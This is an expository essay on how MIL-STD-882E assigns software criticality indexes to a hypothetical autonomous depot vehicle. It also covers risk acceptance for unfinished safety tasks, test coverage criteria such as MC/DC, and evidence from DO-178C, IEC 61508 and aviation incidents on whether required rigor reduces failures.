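This counts only if the scanner is independent of the detection program. It is not independent if its signal passes through the computer that runs the program, because a crash would disable both, or if the two share a power supply whose failure would leave the brakes off. A second detection program on a second computer also gives less protection than it seems to, since Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. Designers can check for independence by looking for any single fault that would disable both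 the software and its backup. If the hazard is catastrophic, wrongly treating the scanner as independent does not change the index, which is 1 either way. If the worst injury were a permanent partial disability, the same mistake would give the program index 2 when it should have index 1.

The designers now fit spring-applied brakes and add a radar unit. A relay circuit releases the brakes only while the program, the scanner and the radar all report a clear path. The program can no longer move the vehicle by itself, because the relays must complete its command, and two independent devices also check the path. The control category is now 3, and the index falls to 2.

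Category 3 requires redundant safeguards for *each* hazardous condition, and this is the requirement most likely to be overlooked when a rating is too generous. If the scanner sweeps at knee height, it will miss someone lying on the ground, and only the radar protects them. If both devices face forward, neither protects anyone when the vehicle reverses. In those conditions the control category is still 2, or even 1, and the function as a whole should keep index 1. Category 3 also depends on the system detecting its own faults. If a radar unit can fail without anyone noticing, it may already have failed when the program misses someone.

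Designers may also replace the relays with a programmable chip, which is cheaper and easier to change. But the standard counts the chip's program as software. If that program could release the brakes by mistake with nothing to stop it, it is in category 1 and needs the full set of tasks. The most demanding work then moves from a large detection program to a small one. This may be a good trade if the designers remember to rate the chip, because a small program is much easier to analyze thoroughly, as Littlewood and Rushby's simple channel was meant to be.

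**The software only advises.** Finally, the designers disconnect the detection program from the brakes. The program marks people on the remote operator's screen, and the operator uses the marks to choose quieter routes. The scanner, radar and relays still stop the vehicle. The control category is 4 and the index is 3.

Software with a screen is easily mislabeled as "advisory." If the operator had to brake on seeing a mark, the program would be displaying information that requires immediate action. That would put it in category 2 at best, and the index would return to 1. The rating therefore depends on how operators use the information, which can change as they get used to it.

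The standard's wording leaves this rating open to dispute, and a program that claims index 3 should expect a reviewer to question it. Category 4 covers information "of a safety-related nature", but the definitions section reserves "safety-related" for marginal and negligible harm and calls software involved in a possible death "safety-critical". On a strict reading, the warning screen would belong in category 3 and have index 2. But then the matrix's entry for category 4 and catastrophic severity would never apply, so the department probably used "safety-related" loosely in category 4.

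### What each index requires

| Index | Analysis | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth safety-specific testing |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth safety-specific testing |
| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth safety-specific testing |
| 4 | None | Safety-specific testing |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers have assessed the function as not safety-related | None |

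Index 2 omits the code analysis required at index 1, and index 3 also omits the design analysis. Index 4 omits the two remaining analyses and no longer requires the testing to be in-depth.

Whitford (2015), in *Software Safety Functionality Hazard Assessment*, a conference briefing on naval weapons, advises engineers to concentrate each analysis on the points where the software makes a safety-critical decision, such as whether it is safe to fire. For the vehicle, the decision is whether anyone is in the way. These decisions depend on data, so the analysts ask what happens if the data are late, corrupted, inconsistent or wrong.

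- **Requirements analysis** checks that the requirements are complete, unambiguous and testable, and that they cover inputs that arrive early, late or never.
- **Architecture analysis** looks at how the parts of the system work together, including whether messages carry error checks and whether one part confirms that it has carried out another's command.
- **Design analysis** looks for problems in timing, in the order of operations, and in how parallel parts of the program share data.
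- **Code analysis** works backward through the code from each critical decision, and may also measure the longest time the code can take to run.

One of Whitford's examples shows an error that could be missed without the last two analyses. A weapon's program has two threads, sequences of instructions that run side by side and can interrupt each other. The first thread checks that the weapon is not shut down and prepares to start the fuzing sequence. Before it starts the sequence, the second thread detects a critical fault and shuts the weapon down. The first thread then resumes and starts the fuzing. Each thread looks correct when read alone, and the program fails only if the interruption falls between the check and the action. The fix is to lock the weapon's state before checking it rather than after.

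The same fault in the vehicle could release the brakes just after the program had applied them. Design analysis would cover this fault at index 1 or 2. At index 3, it might be found only if the timing of a test happened to fall within a gap of a few millionths of a second.

The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities turn these headings into a table of tasks. Some apply to every program. Beyond those, the table requires 26 tasks at index 4 in the requirements, design, coding and testing phases, 37 at index 3, 48 at index 2 and 53 at index 1. Some of the differences are:

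| Task | Index 3 | Index 2 | Index 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace safety requirements to hazards, design and code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Add requirements for tolerating faults | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Retest every updated safety function in full | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run every program statement at least once in testing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separate the most critical code from the rest | No | Yes | Yes |
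| Test abnormal inputs and failure conditions from the hazard analysis | No | Yes | Yes |
| Check simulations against real hardware | No | Yes | Yes |
| Walk through the critical code in detail | No | No | Yes |
| Show in testing that each condition can change a decision by itself | No | No | Yes |

The advisory version of the detection program still needs about 70% as many tasks as the version that works alone. The five tasks required only at index 1 are mostly close study of the code, which takes more work in a larger program, so the advisory version may save more than 30% of the effort.

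Three of the testing tasks measure how thoroughly the tests have exercised the code. Suppose the vehicle should brake if the camera *or* the heat sensor detects a person, but the programmer has written *and*. Testers drive it toward a heated dummy, which both sensors detect, and it brakes. That test runs the braking instruction, which is all that index 3's measure, statement coverage, requires for that instruction. They then drive it down an empty road, where neither sensor detects anything, and it keeps going. Each sensor has now reported both yes and no, and the program has made both decisions. The two tests satisfy index 2's measure, condition/decision coverage, without revealing the fault.

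At index 1 the tests must show that each sensor's report can change the decision by itself, a criterion called modified condition/decision coverage. The testers must therefore try a case in which only the camera detects a person. The vehicle drives on, and they find the fault. Good testers at index 3 might also try this case, but the coverage rule there does not require it. Even the strictest coverage measure applies only to code that exists. If nobody wrote a requirement to look behind a reversing vehicle, no coverage figure will reveal the omission, and the program depends on the requirements analysis to catch it.

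The guide and Whitford seem to differ on what "in-depth" testing means at index 3. Whitford suggests considering tests with out-of-range values, deliberate faults and heavy load at all three upper levels. The guide's task of testing abnormal inputs starts at index 2, although its table requires some testing of failure modes at every level.

He also says that programs often assign the index, label the relevant requirements as "safety", test those requirements and stop. At best, this shows that they have done the work for index 3. For the first three versions of the vehicle, the missing analyses would become a documented risk that an official must decide whether to accept.

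### Who may change the tasks

The matrix and the task list have different rules. To use a different matrix, a program needs formal approval under the policy of its military service or agency, and Appendix B advises that the new matrix should require at least as much work as the original. Military organizations can also publish their own tailoring of the standard, as the Space and Missile Systems Center did in *Tailoring for MIL-STD-882E Including SMC Safety Requirements* (2019).

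The detailed task table is easier to change. The contractor and the program office buying the system may tailor it together if they explain the changes and both approve them. The guide favors changing which levels a task applies to over rewording the task. In its example, a program with little time and an extraordinary number of safety requirements limits one review to those involving catastrophic or critical harm. The guide acknowledges that money and schedules may influence these choices, and warns that this will probably add risk.

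Both parties who approve the changes have reasons to want less work, since the contractor saves effort and the program office gets its vehicle sooner. The safety boards that later review the system have less of a stake in the schedule, but the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities only "highly recommend" getting their agreement. Even at index 1, independent reviews of the requirements, design and code are required only if the customer or the contract directs them. If the contract leaves out the safety tasks, the contractor has no contractual basis for doing them.

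### Why the index is not a measure of risk

The matrix leaves out probability, so it "is not an assessment of risk", in the Department of Defense's words. Engineers assign the index before anyone has examined the software, so a good detection program and a bad one get the same index if they do the same job in the same vehicle. Finishing the tasks doesn't change the index either, though the results help determine the vehicle's rating in the ordinary risk matrix.

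The standard pairs each index with a risk level, but only for tasks that a program has not completed, so Index 3 does not mean Medium risk.

A calculation shows how much the two can differ. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities advise engineers to set the software's failure probability to 1 when they draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to a hazard. This shows how much protection the rest of the design provides. Suppose the scanner and the radar each fail to stop the vehicle one time in 1,000, independently, and the relays never fail.

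| Vehicle | Control category | Index | Chance of hitting a person in its path if the detection program fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scanner added | 2 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Scanner and radar, software can only ask | 3 | 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Scanner and radar, software only advises | 4 | 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Adding the scanner makes a collision a thousand times less likely, but the index stays at 1. Making the software advisory moves the index from 2 to 3, a less demanding level, without changing the chance of a collision. The index measures how much the engineers need to know about the detection program, while the last column measures how safe the vehicle is without it.

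Even the last column depends on software. Scanners and radar units usually contain their own programs, and if the engineers assume those programs fail too, every figure in the column becomes 1. To justify a lower figure, they have to rate those programs as well and do the tasks that each program's index requires.

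## Recording unfinished work and known defects as risk

The software criticality index is not a risk level, but an official must accept a risk level before anyone works near the vehicle. A program assigns one to software when it leaves required tasks unfinished or finds a defect while doing them.

### Unfinished tasks

Table VI, a mandatory part of MIL-STD-882E, assigns a risk level to any software function whose required tasks are missing or incomplete. The level depends only on the function's software criticality index. Department of Defense acquisition policy determines who may accept the risk.

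| Index | Level recorded if tasks are missing | Who may accept the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | The head of acquisition for the military service or agency, if the users' representative agrees |
| 2 | Serious | The executive over a group of programs, if the users' representative agrees |
| 3 | Medium | The program manager |
| 4 | Low | The program manager |
| 5 | None, because no tasks apply | Nobody needs to |

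The program manager, the government official in charge of the purchase, must either pay for the missing tasks or prepare a formal risk assessment so that the right official can accept the risk. The manager must document the decision. Nobody has to estimate how likely the software is to fail, so a manager can't avoid a High rating by arguing that failure is unlikely.

The rule also applies when the contract leaves out a safety task. The program must still record the missing work as a risk, so the program office can't avoid this by not asking for the work.

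By the example numbers in Appendix A, the ordinary matrix rates a fatal hazard High only if its probability is at least one in 1,000. A program that leaves index 1 work unfinished on such a hazard is in the same position as if engineers had found a probability that high. The rule is much more lenient at index 3. A program can record a Medium risk for advisory software that nobody has analyzed, which is the matrix's rating for a fatal hazard with a probability below one in a million. The department presumably reasons that something else protects people when software only advises, and analysts should have checked that protection when they assigned the control category.

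Table VI and the matrix can conflict at index 4. Software that only influences decisions has index 4 if the worst injury is a permanent partial disability, so unfinished work on it counts as Low risk. The matrix never rates such a hazard below Medium. The two are compatible if Table VI covers only the software's share of the risk and engineers rate the whole mishap separately. The department's phrase "contributions to system risk" fits that reading. In his 2012 outline of the procedure, however, Smith assigns the Table VI level to the hazard itself, which could let a program record a lower level than the matrix allows.

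### Leaving out the code analysis

The detection software on the vehicle with the laser scanner has a software criticality index of 1. The engineers have analyzed its requirements, architecture and design and finished the in-depth testing, but the code analysis would take three more months and the depot wants the vehicle now. If the depot gets the vehicle without that analysis, the program office must record a High risk.

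The program would have to record the same risk level if the engineers had done no analysis or testing, because Table VI gives no partial credit. A manager who knows that one task cannot be completed gains nothing under the rule by paying for the others. Those tasks are then useful mainly for finding defects and informing the official who has to accept the risk. The scanner also gets no credit, though it makes a collision 1,000 times less likely.

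The manager could also change the design. *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)* (Smith, 2018) points out that extra hardware safeguards can lower the control category, which may save a program the cost of complex tasks such as code analysis. With the radar and the relays added, the index is 2, so the program does not need code analysis and has no gap to record. Spending money on safeguards instead of analysis is a good exchange if the safeguards are independent.

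If the manager chooses risk acceptance, the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities require the official's signature before both tests and operations. A program can ask the official to accept the risk of a single event, such as a trial. It could run the vehicle in an empty, fenced yard while the code analysis continues, and later ask for permission to run it among people.

### Rating a known defect

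Suppose the manager pays for the code analysis, and it finds a timing fault, like the one in Whitford's weapon, that can release the vehicle's brakes at the wrong moment. The obvious response is to fix the fault and test again. To use the vehicle before then, the program needs a risk level for the defect.

Appendix B contains a table for this, Table B-I. Analysts assume that the defect has occurred and count the independent, working safeguards that still stand between it and the mishap. For a catastrophic or critical mishap, the levels are:

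| Safeguards remaining | Risk level |
|---|---|
| None | High |
| One | Serious |
| Two | Medium |
| Three | Low |

The vehicle with the scanner has one remaining safeguard, so the defect is a Serious risk. This assumes the scanner can hold the brakes on by itself. If the program's release command also cancels the scanner's braking, no safeguard remains and the risk is High. The remote operator doesn't count as a safeguard because they can't react in time.

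A defect that could cause only marginal or negligible harm is a Serious risk if it can lead directly to the mishap, Medium if it leaves the system one failure away from the mishap, and Low if two safeguards remain. A defect that could directly bruise someone is therefore a Serious risk, although negligible harm never rates above Medium in the ordinary matrix.

Comparing the two tables for three versions of the vehicle shows an advantage of the method:

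| Vehicle | Index | Level if required tasks are unfinished | Level if engineers find the timing fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 1 | High | High |
| Scanner added | 1 | High | Serious |
| Scanner and radar, software can only ask | 2 | Serious | Medium |

None of these versions assigns a known fault a higher risk level than unfinished work, and two assign it a lower one. Engineers can study a known fault and check which safeguards would catch it, whereas unfinished work could leave any number of faults undetected. A manager who follows both tables therefore has no reason to skip the analysis for fear of finding a fault.

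Counting safeguards doesn't account for how often a defect occurs, so a timing fault that appears once in ten years gets the same risk level as one that appears every morning. This is sensible when nobody knows the frequency, but otherwise it discards information.

The count also treats all safeguards, machine or human, as equally good. If the fault always occurs and the one remaining safeguard fails one time in 10,000, the mishap's probability is one in 10,000, which the ordinary matrix rates Serious for a fatal hazard, as Table B-I does. The vehicle's scanner fails one time in 1,000, which would make the matrix rating High. People are often less reliable than the scanner. The Department of the Air Force, in its 2026 rules for the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, puts human error in safety-critical work at between one in 1,000 and one in ten. When a human action is one of the main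 protections, those rules don't allow a probability level below "occasional". For a fatal hazard at that level, the standard's matrix would give High, while Table B-I would give Serious.

Table B-I is guidance, and the mandatory text refers to it only as an example. In his 2012 briefing, Smith tells programs they should use it. A program can rate defects another way without special permission, but it needs formal approval to replace Table VI.

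### How software evidence enters the system's risk rating

Both tables deal with the software's share of the risk, but the official accepts the risk of the whole mishap, which a worn brake or a distracted operator can also cause. The program records each hazard in a tracking system that the contractor and the government can both read. For the vehicle hitting a person, the record would list the hardware, software and operator causes, the safeguard against each, and the evidence that each safeguard works. Engineers then rate the mishap in the ordinary matrix, which requires a probability level.

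The rigor tasks give engineers confidence in the software, which they then have to turn into a probability level. Appendix B calls for safety engineers and developers to assess their confidence in each safety-significant function and include the results in the formal risk assessment. It doesn't explain how much confidence justifies "remote" rather than "occasional". The Air Force's rules for Arnold at least don't allow analysts to drop a hazard because they can't quantify it.

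The joint handbook, which Smith quotes in his 2018 briefing, requires setting the software's failure probability to 1 in a fault tree "where no supporting analysis or assurance rationale is provided". This condition implies that finished rigor tasks could justify a lower figure, but it doesn't specify how much lower.

The probability assigned to software failure can greatly change the assessed risk. Smith built a fault tree for an imaginary launcher that might fire by accident, in which hardware failed one time in 10,000 and operators one time in 1,000. With software that always fails, the probability of an accidental launch was 1.01 in a million. When he lowered the software's failure probability to one in ten, the result fell to about four in a trillion. By Appendix A's example numbers, a fatal launch would move from "remote" to "improbable" and its risk from Serious to Medium. The drop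 is so steep because the tree multiplies the probabilities of several software failures as if the failures were independent, which Knight and Leveson's experiment gives engineers good reason to doubt. Smith was testing a way to check control categories and did not recommend either figure.

For the vehicle with the scanner, the detection program might need only a modest failure rate that testing can measure. If the program misses a person in at most one of 1,000 encounters, and the scanner fails independently at the same rate, the vehicle hits someone in at most one encounter in a million. About 3,000 realistic trials without a miss would support the program's 1-in-1,000 rate with 95% confidence, if the conditions for a good statistical test hold.

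But, as with the truck's brake valve, the rating depends on what the engineers divide by. A chance of one in a million per encounter is "remote", which makes a fatal hazard Serious. If ten people a day step in front of the vehicle for ten years, it has 36,500 encounters, and the chance of a collision over its life is about 3.6%. That is "probable", which makes the risk High. To show by testing, with 95% confidence, that the lifetime chance was below one in a million, the engineers would need about 110 billion encounters in which the program never missed.

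If the engineers finish every task and find no defect, Table VI no longer applies and there is nothing to rate with Table B-I. They must then choose a probability level using only the matrix and their own judgment. Two careful teams could finish the same 53 tasks on the same program and choose different levels, and the standard gives no rule for deciding between them. The department does not require a failure probability for the software, but it still requires a probability level for the mishap, and that level includes a judgment about the software.

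A program that develops only a software package has no vehicle to rate. *Software Safety Analysis* (Smith, 2014) advises such a program to consider how people will use the package, even if the program isn't responsible for that use. If the software can't contribute to a mishap, the program should write down why.

### Accepting the risk instead of doing the work

The Table VI rule makes missing evidence count against the program. Skipping index 1 or 2 work requires a signature from someone more senior, who is less likely to be under pressure from the program's schedule. The users, who bear the risk, must also agree. The rule works even if nobody can estimate how likely the software is to fail.

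However, a program can satisfy the rule by getting an official's signature instead of doing the work. The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as any risk the appropriate official is willing to accept without further mitigation. The standard sets no limit on the risk an official may accept, though a similar rule for AI developers could. It also doesn't require programs to publish these decisions, so outsiders can't tell how often officials accept a High risk rather than spend three months on analysis.

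The check is weakest at indexes 3 and 4, where the program manager both controls the money and accepts the risk, and doesn't need the users' formal agreement. A manager could skip all the analysis of the vehicle's warning screen, which has index 3, record a Medium risk and accept it the same day.

Arnold's rules are stricter in some respects. They treat a Serious software risk as High, so the complex's commander must approve it, while a lower-ranking commander can approve a Serious risk in the ordinary matrix. The complex also reviews High risks every year, Medium risks every two years and Low risks every three, and reassesses them when the system changes. The Department of Defense's standard requires a new acceptance after fielding if a new hazard appears or the known risk changes. Fixed review dates make it less likely that an acceptance will stay in force after the reasons for it no longer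 hold.

The rule also depends on what the program counts as a finished task. If the contractor and program office tailor the detailed walk-through of critical code out of the index 1 list, they must still do some code analysis, but the standard doesn't specify how much, so they could do very little and record no gap. Badly done work could also go unrecorded. Appendix B advises programs to treat insufficient evidence as risk, but this is guidance, not a requirement, and it works only if someone notices that the evidence is insufficient.

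Finding a hazard late limits the manager's choices. According to the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities, the chance to influence the design has usually passed by the end of software testing, leaving only procedures and training to control a hazard. The Department of Defense advises against relying on those alone when the harm could be catastrophic or critical, so the manager may then have to choose between a long delay and asking for the risk to be accepted. The Authorities require a program to keep any unmet safety requirement on record and give it priority in the next version, which prevents a deferral from becoming permanent unnoticed.

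System safety practitioners have published more about how to use the software method than about whether the Table VI rule is a good one. In a 2013 briefing, Walker reports several inquiries about applying the method. The people asking were referred to Appendix B, the joint handbook and the working group that wrote both, and Walker adds that the work needs people with the right expertise. This advice may help an engineer confused by the tables, but it doesn't help an official decide when to refuse a risk.

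Walker also reports that contractors were rating hazards "eliminated" that still existed. He replies that the government program office must check a contractor's ratings before seeking acceptance, and that the standard needs no change. Table VI relies on the same check, because the program office has to notice unfinished tasks. More recently, DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a Defense Department notice for a webinar on Army safety certification, says risk assessment techniques and criteria need adapting as software changes.

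Even a program that completes every task learns little about how much risk remains. The Department of Defense writes that completing the tasks increases confidence in the software and reduces the number of contributors to hazards. But Appendix B states only that the likelihood of software contributing to a mishap "may be reduced", and gives no figure.

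## Checking whether required rigor reduces failures

Civil aviation, industrial control and medical devices also have rigor requirements for software, and aviation has decades of public accident reports. Engineers in those fields have argued for years about whether the extra work prevents failures.

### Three other ways to connect rigor and probability

DO-178C is the main standard for software in civil aircraft. RTCA, a US standards body, published edition B in 1992 and edition C, with few changes to the core text, in 2011. Before developers apply the standard, a separate safety assessment of the aircraft determines how bad a failure of each function would be, which sets the software's level from A to E. Each level has a list of objectives, such as reviewing the software's requirements against those of the larger system. The European regulator, EASA, tells applicants in *AMC 20-115D Airborne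 Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* to satisfy every objective for the assigned level.

*DO-178C Guidance*, a page by Rapita Systems, which sells software testing tools, gives the number of objectives at each level. Objectives "with independence" require a check by someone other than the person who did the work.

| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence |
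|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 |

Moving from B to A adds only two objectives but 12 independent checks. The largest increase in work is from D to C, which adds 36 objectives.

Rapita Systems also lists a failure rate beside each level, with one in a billion beside level A. That rate applies to the aircraft function, not its software. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), a separate guideline for whole aircraft systems, ARP 4754, sets the acceptable failure probability for each function, such as 10⁻⁹ per hour for flight control. Daniels and Tudor quote a warning in DO-178C that developing software to a level does not give it a failure rate, and that safety analysts can't use the levels as they use hardware failure rates. The analyst therefore has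 a numerical target for the function, measured failure rates for its hardware, and a level for its software.

IEC 61508, a general international standard for electronic safety systems, connects rigor and failure rates more directly. It has four safety integrity levels, each with a band of failure rates. A function that runs continuously must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours at level 1, and fewer than one per 100 million hours at level 4. The standard also recommends techniques for each level. According to Ganssle, an engineer who writes about embedded software, it highly recommends coding standards at every level. It recommends formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check software, at levels 2 and 3 and highly recommends them at level 4. He cites an estimate that level 3 software takes about 1.7 times the effort of an ordinary product. *Foreseeing the Impact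 of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (Sovrano and Masetti, 2022) notes that the standard does not recommend AI at level 2 or above, partly because AI is harder to understand, predict and test.

An optional annex sets out how much failure-free history existing software needs, which at level 4 is 300,000 demands or 3 billion hours for 95% confidence. Few developers could collect that much, so most rely on the recommended techniques. A developer who uses every technique for level 3 may call the software "level 3", and a customer may take this to mean fewer than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours. But nobody has measured that rate, and using the techniques doesn't guarantee it. Lohn, who compared the levels of several standards by failure rate, warned that treating them only as tolerable failure rates does the standards a disservice.

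The 2006 edition of IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, required manufacturers to assume that any software malfunction that could lead to a hazard had a 100% probability of occurring. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device manufacturers, objects that this made the risk of standalone software look unacceptable almost automatically. If a program is certain to display the wrong medication, harm can be avoided only if someone notices or the patient tolerates the drug. The 2015 amendment kept the assumption only for choosing the software's safety class, which determines how much work the standard requires. Manufacturers may use a lower probability when estimating the risk.

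The Johner Institute suggests that newly written software should fail in at most one use in 100 if developers follow good practice and test nearly all the code. It offers no data showing that these practices achieve that rate, but the claim is modest enough to test. About 300 realistic uses without a failure would support it at 95% confidence.

### What the strictest coverage rule catches

At level A, DO-178C requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which each condition must change a decision by itself, as the military guide does at index 1. A simplified example is the program that raises an airliner's ground spoilers, the panels on the wings that help hold the aircraft on the runway after landing. Suppose it should raise them only if the pilots have armed them, the left landing gear carries weight, and the right landing gear carries weight. Three yes-or-no conditions have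 eight combinations, but testers need only four:

| Test | Armed | Weight on left | Weight on right | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Spoilers rise |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Spoilers stay down |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Spoilers stay down |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Spoilers stay down |

Tests 2, 3 and 4 each differ from test 1 in one condition, and each time the result changes. If the programmer forgot to check the right landing gear, the spoilers would rise in test 4 and the testers would find the fault. This method saves more tests as the number of conditions grows. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, but 11 tests can be enough.

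A correct program passes all four tests. In September 1993, an Airbus A320 ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw. According to Daniels and Tudor, one contributing factor was that the spoilers and engine thrust reversers deployed late, because a requirement allowed them to deploy only when both main landing gear struts registered weight. Tests 3 and 4 reproduce that situation, and testers would have recorded the spoilers staying down as a pass. MC/DC therefore cannot reveal that a requirement is wrong, just as it cannot reveal that one is missing.

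There is little public evidence on how many faults the criterion catches in practice. The Johner Institute cites a study of hundreds of open-source projects in which statement coverage, the simplest measure, predicted the quality of a test suite better than branch or path coverage. Tests that ran 80% of the statements could be expected to find about 70% of the defects. The projects were all written in Java and the defects were artificial changes to the code, so the result may not carry over to flight control software. It does show that more demanding measures need evidence of their own.

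### The airliner record

The best-known evidence for rigor is the safety record of aircraft whose software developers followed DO-178B or DO-178C. In *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, Daniels (2014) wrote that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and that nobody had attributed a hull loss (an accident that destroys the aircraft or damages it beyond repair) in passenger service to software failure. He called this comforting and surprising. Daniels and Tudor repeated the claim in 2022, when the number of jets had reached 27,012.

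A rough calculation shows how impressive the record is. If 20,000 jets each flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they would fly 1.8 billion hours. With no such loss in that time, the formula for failure-free running gives an upper bound of about 1.7 losses per billion hours at 95% confidence. This bound covers every critical program on board, so the average rate per program must be lower still. But the record pools many different programs, old and new, and their average is weak evidence about the next one.

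Daniels and Tudor make the careful claim that no hull loss in passenger service resulted from software failing to implement its requirements correctly. Levy and Perl claim more broadly that no recorded commercial crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under the standard. A reader could easily misread this as meaning that software has played no part in any crash.

Software has played a part in several accidents, including Warsaw. In July 2007, another A320 overran the runway at São Paulo. One of its thrust reversers was out of service, and the pilot pulled only the other engine's lever into reverse. As its requirements specified, the software would not deploy either reverser unless both levers were at idle or in reverse. Daniels reports that in most of the incidents in one compendium of computer-related events on commercial aircraft, the software correctly implemented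 requirements that were unsafe in some unforeseen circumstance.

The claim also omits failures from which the crew recovered. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a National Research Council report, describes two from 2005. On a Boeing 777 out of Perth, the pilot received warnings that the aircraft was flying too fast and that it was about to stall. A motion sensor had failed, and a software flaw kept the unit that used it from rechecking the sensor's status after a restart. The pilot disconnected the autopilot, and the aircraft climbed 2,000 feet before he regained control and landed. On an Airbus A340 to London, faulty logic left a failing fuel computer in control although a working backup was available. One engine lost power, and the crew diverted to Amsterdam.

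These pilots kept software failures from becoming accidents, so the failures don't appear in the accident statistics. Daniels worries that the industry has relied less on automation than it thought, and that crews are becoming less able to cope when automation fails. If he is right, the same software could have a worse accident record with less practiced pilots.

Ground software is another omission. A Korean Air jumbo jet crashed in Guam in 1997, killing more than 200 people, and the National Research Council considers it almost certain that a correctly configured altitude warning system would have prevented the crash. In September 2004, a countdown timer in the software at the Palmdale, California, air traffic control center reached zero and shut the system down, much as the truck computer's clock would after fifty days. The center lost voice contact with its aircraft, and the backup failed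 within a minute. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew of the bug and had ordered a restart every 30 days until it finished distributing a fix, but staff did not follow the order. Aircraft came too close together at least five times, and their onboard collision avoidance systems prevented any collision.

Even a complete record would not show that following the standard made the software safe. The NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway point out in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that a third factor, such as the care of the developers, could produce both compliance and safe software. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, Rushby (2011) thought that DO-178B seemed effective, probably because its instructions were sound and people carried them out diligently. He also suggested that safety culture, experience and conservatism might have helped, and that outsourcing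 could weaken these strengths. An industry that adopted only DO-178B's objectives might therefore not get the same results as aviation.

### Comparing one level with another

If more rigor reduces failures, software developed at a higher level of rigor should fail less often. Daniels found no public evidence of the defect rate at level A, or of any difference between the five levels. He cited one comparison, which German, an engineer at the British defense company QinetiQ, published in *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (2003).

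German summarized the results of static analysis, which examines code without running it, for military aircraft programs of 3,000 to 300,000 lines. Level A requires MC/DC and level B does not, but their anomaly rates did not differ significantly. The programming language mattered far more. The worst program in C had 500 anomalies per 1,000 lines, while programs in SPARK, a restricted form of Ada designed for proof, averaged four. About 1% of anomalies had safety implications.

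German argued that developers should do both testing and static analysis, because even the most extensive testing leaves anomalies that static analysis can find.

Daniels himself later described a serious flaw in the comparison. In *Thorough Test Suite?* (2019), a post to a system safety mailing list, he explained that he had led one of the teams that analyzed this software, which was for the C-130J transport aircraft. Because of schedule pressure, the teams examined most of it before it had been through full DO-178B verification. He had personally analyzed the C program with 500 anomalies per 1,000 lines. Its code did not match its design, which did not match its requirements.

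His objection largely undermines the result. Levels A and B differ mainly in how thoroughly people check the software, so code from the two levels should look similar before most of the checking. The teams also looked only at A and B, which have 71 and 69 objectives. Comparing A with D, which has 26, would have been more likely to show any difference.

Other studies measure how many defects remain in software that has passed its checks. Ladkin (2005) reports that he and three other specialists agreed that good practice leaves fewer than one defect per 1,000 lines. *Experience with static analysis* (Stroud, 2026) describes using a static analysis tool to look for faults in a mature, widely used industrial control system. The tool flagged 2,462 possible problems. After reviewers removed false alarms, harmless findings and duplicates, eight remained in about 120,000 lines, or 0.07 per 1,000.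 Stroud quotes a rule of thumb that anything below 0.1 is exceptional.

Six of the eight were race conditions, in which the result depends on the order of two events, as in Whitford's weapon. In one of them, the program copied a 32-bit clock in two halves, and the clock could advance between the two copies. Stroud calculated that this would happen about once in 20.8 years on a device that read the clock once a second, so ordinary testing would almost never reveal the fault. A site with 60 devices would see it about every four months.

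This is good evidence that careful development and analysis can produce code with few defects. It can't show that a higher level produces fewer defects, because Stroud had no similar system from a lower level to compare. A low defect count also doesn't guarantee a low failure rate. One error in 20.8 years is about 5.5 per million hours. If every such error were dangerous, this single defect would put the device outside IEC 61508's level 2, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Conversely, the Johner Institute cites estimates that Windows XP had over a million defects but averaged 300 hours between failures.

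### Process evidence and product evidence

Much of the criticism of rigor requirements concerns the kind of evidence they produce. Process evidence describes how people built the software, including who reviewed the design, which coding rules the programmers followed, and whether managers controlled changes. Product evidence describes the software itself. For the depot vehicle, a signed record that two engineers reviewed the timing of the braking program is process evidence. An analysis showing that no sequence of interruptions can release the brakes while someone is in the way is product evidence.

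According to *The Use of Formal Methods*, a book chapter on safety-related systems, requirements for software mostly concern the development process, partly because engineers can't measure software risk statistically at the levels they need. This approach is understandable, but it assumes that a good process leads to good software.

A National Research Council committee judged that certification schemes for dependable software had a mixed record, with some largely ineffective and some counterproductive. Developers of dependable systems did more reviews, documentation and testing than commercial developers but used the same underlying methods, which the committee thought inadequate for complex applications. It cited a US Food and Drug Administration study of 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998. Faulty software caused 242 of them, and in 192 of those cases the developers had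 introduced the defect while maintaining the software, so rigor before the first release would not have caught it.

The National Research Council proposed that developers start by stating exactly which properties a system has and under what conditions, then supply evidence for those claims. To satisfy a reviewer, the builders of the braking program would have to claim, for example, that the vehicle stops for any standing adult within six meters in daylight, and show that it does, rather than submit a list of completed tasks.

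John McDermid, a software engineer at the University of York, has similarly questioned how far risk varies with the levels in the standards, and has discussed frameworks for product evidence as an alternative to prescribing a process. In *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests* (2014), he adds that standards come out of a social process, don't describe what any company does, and leave much to interpretation. That would explain why published standards for similar software differ so much.

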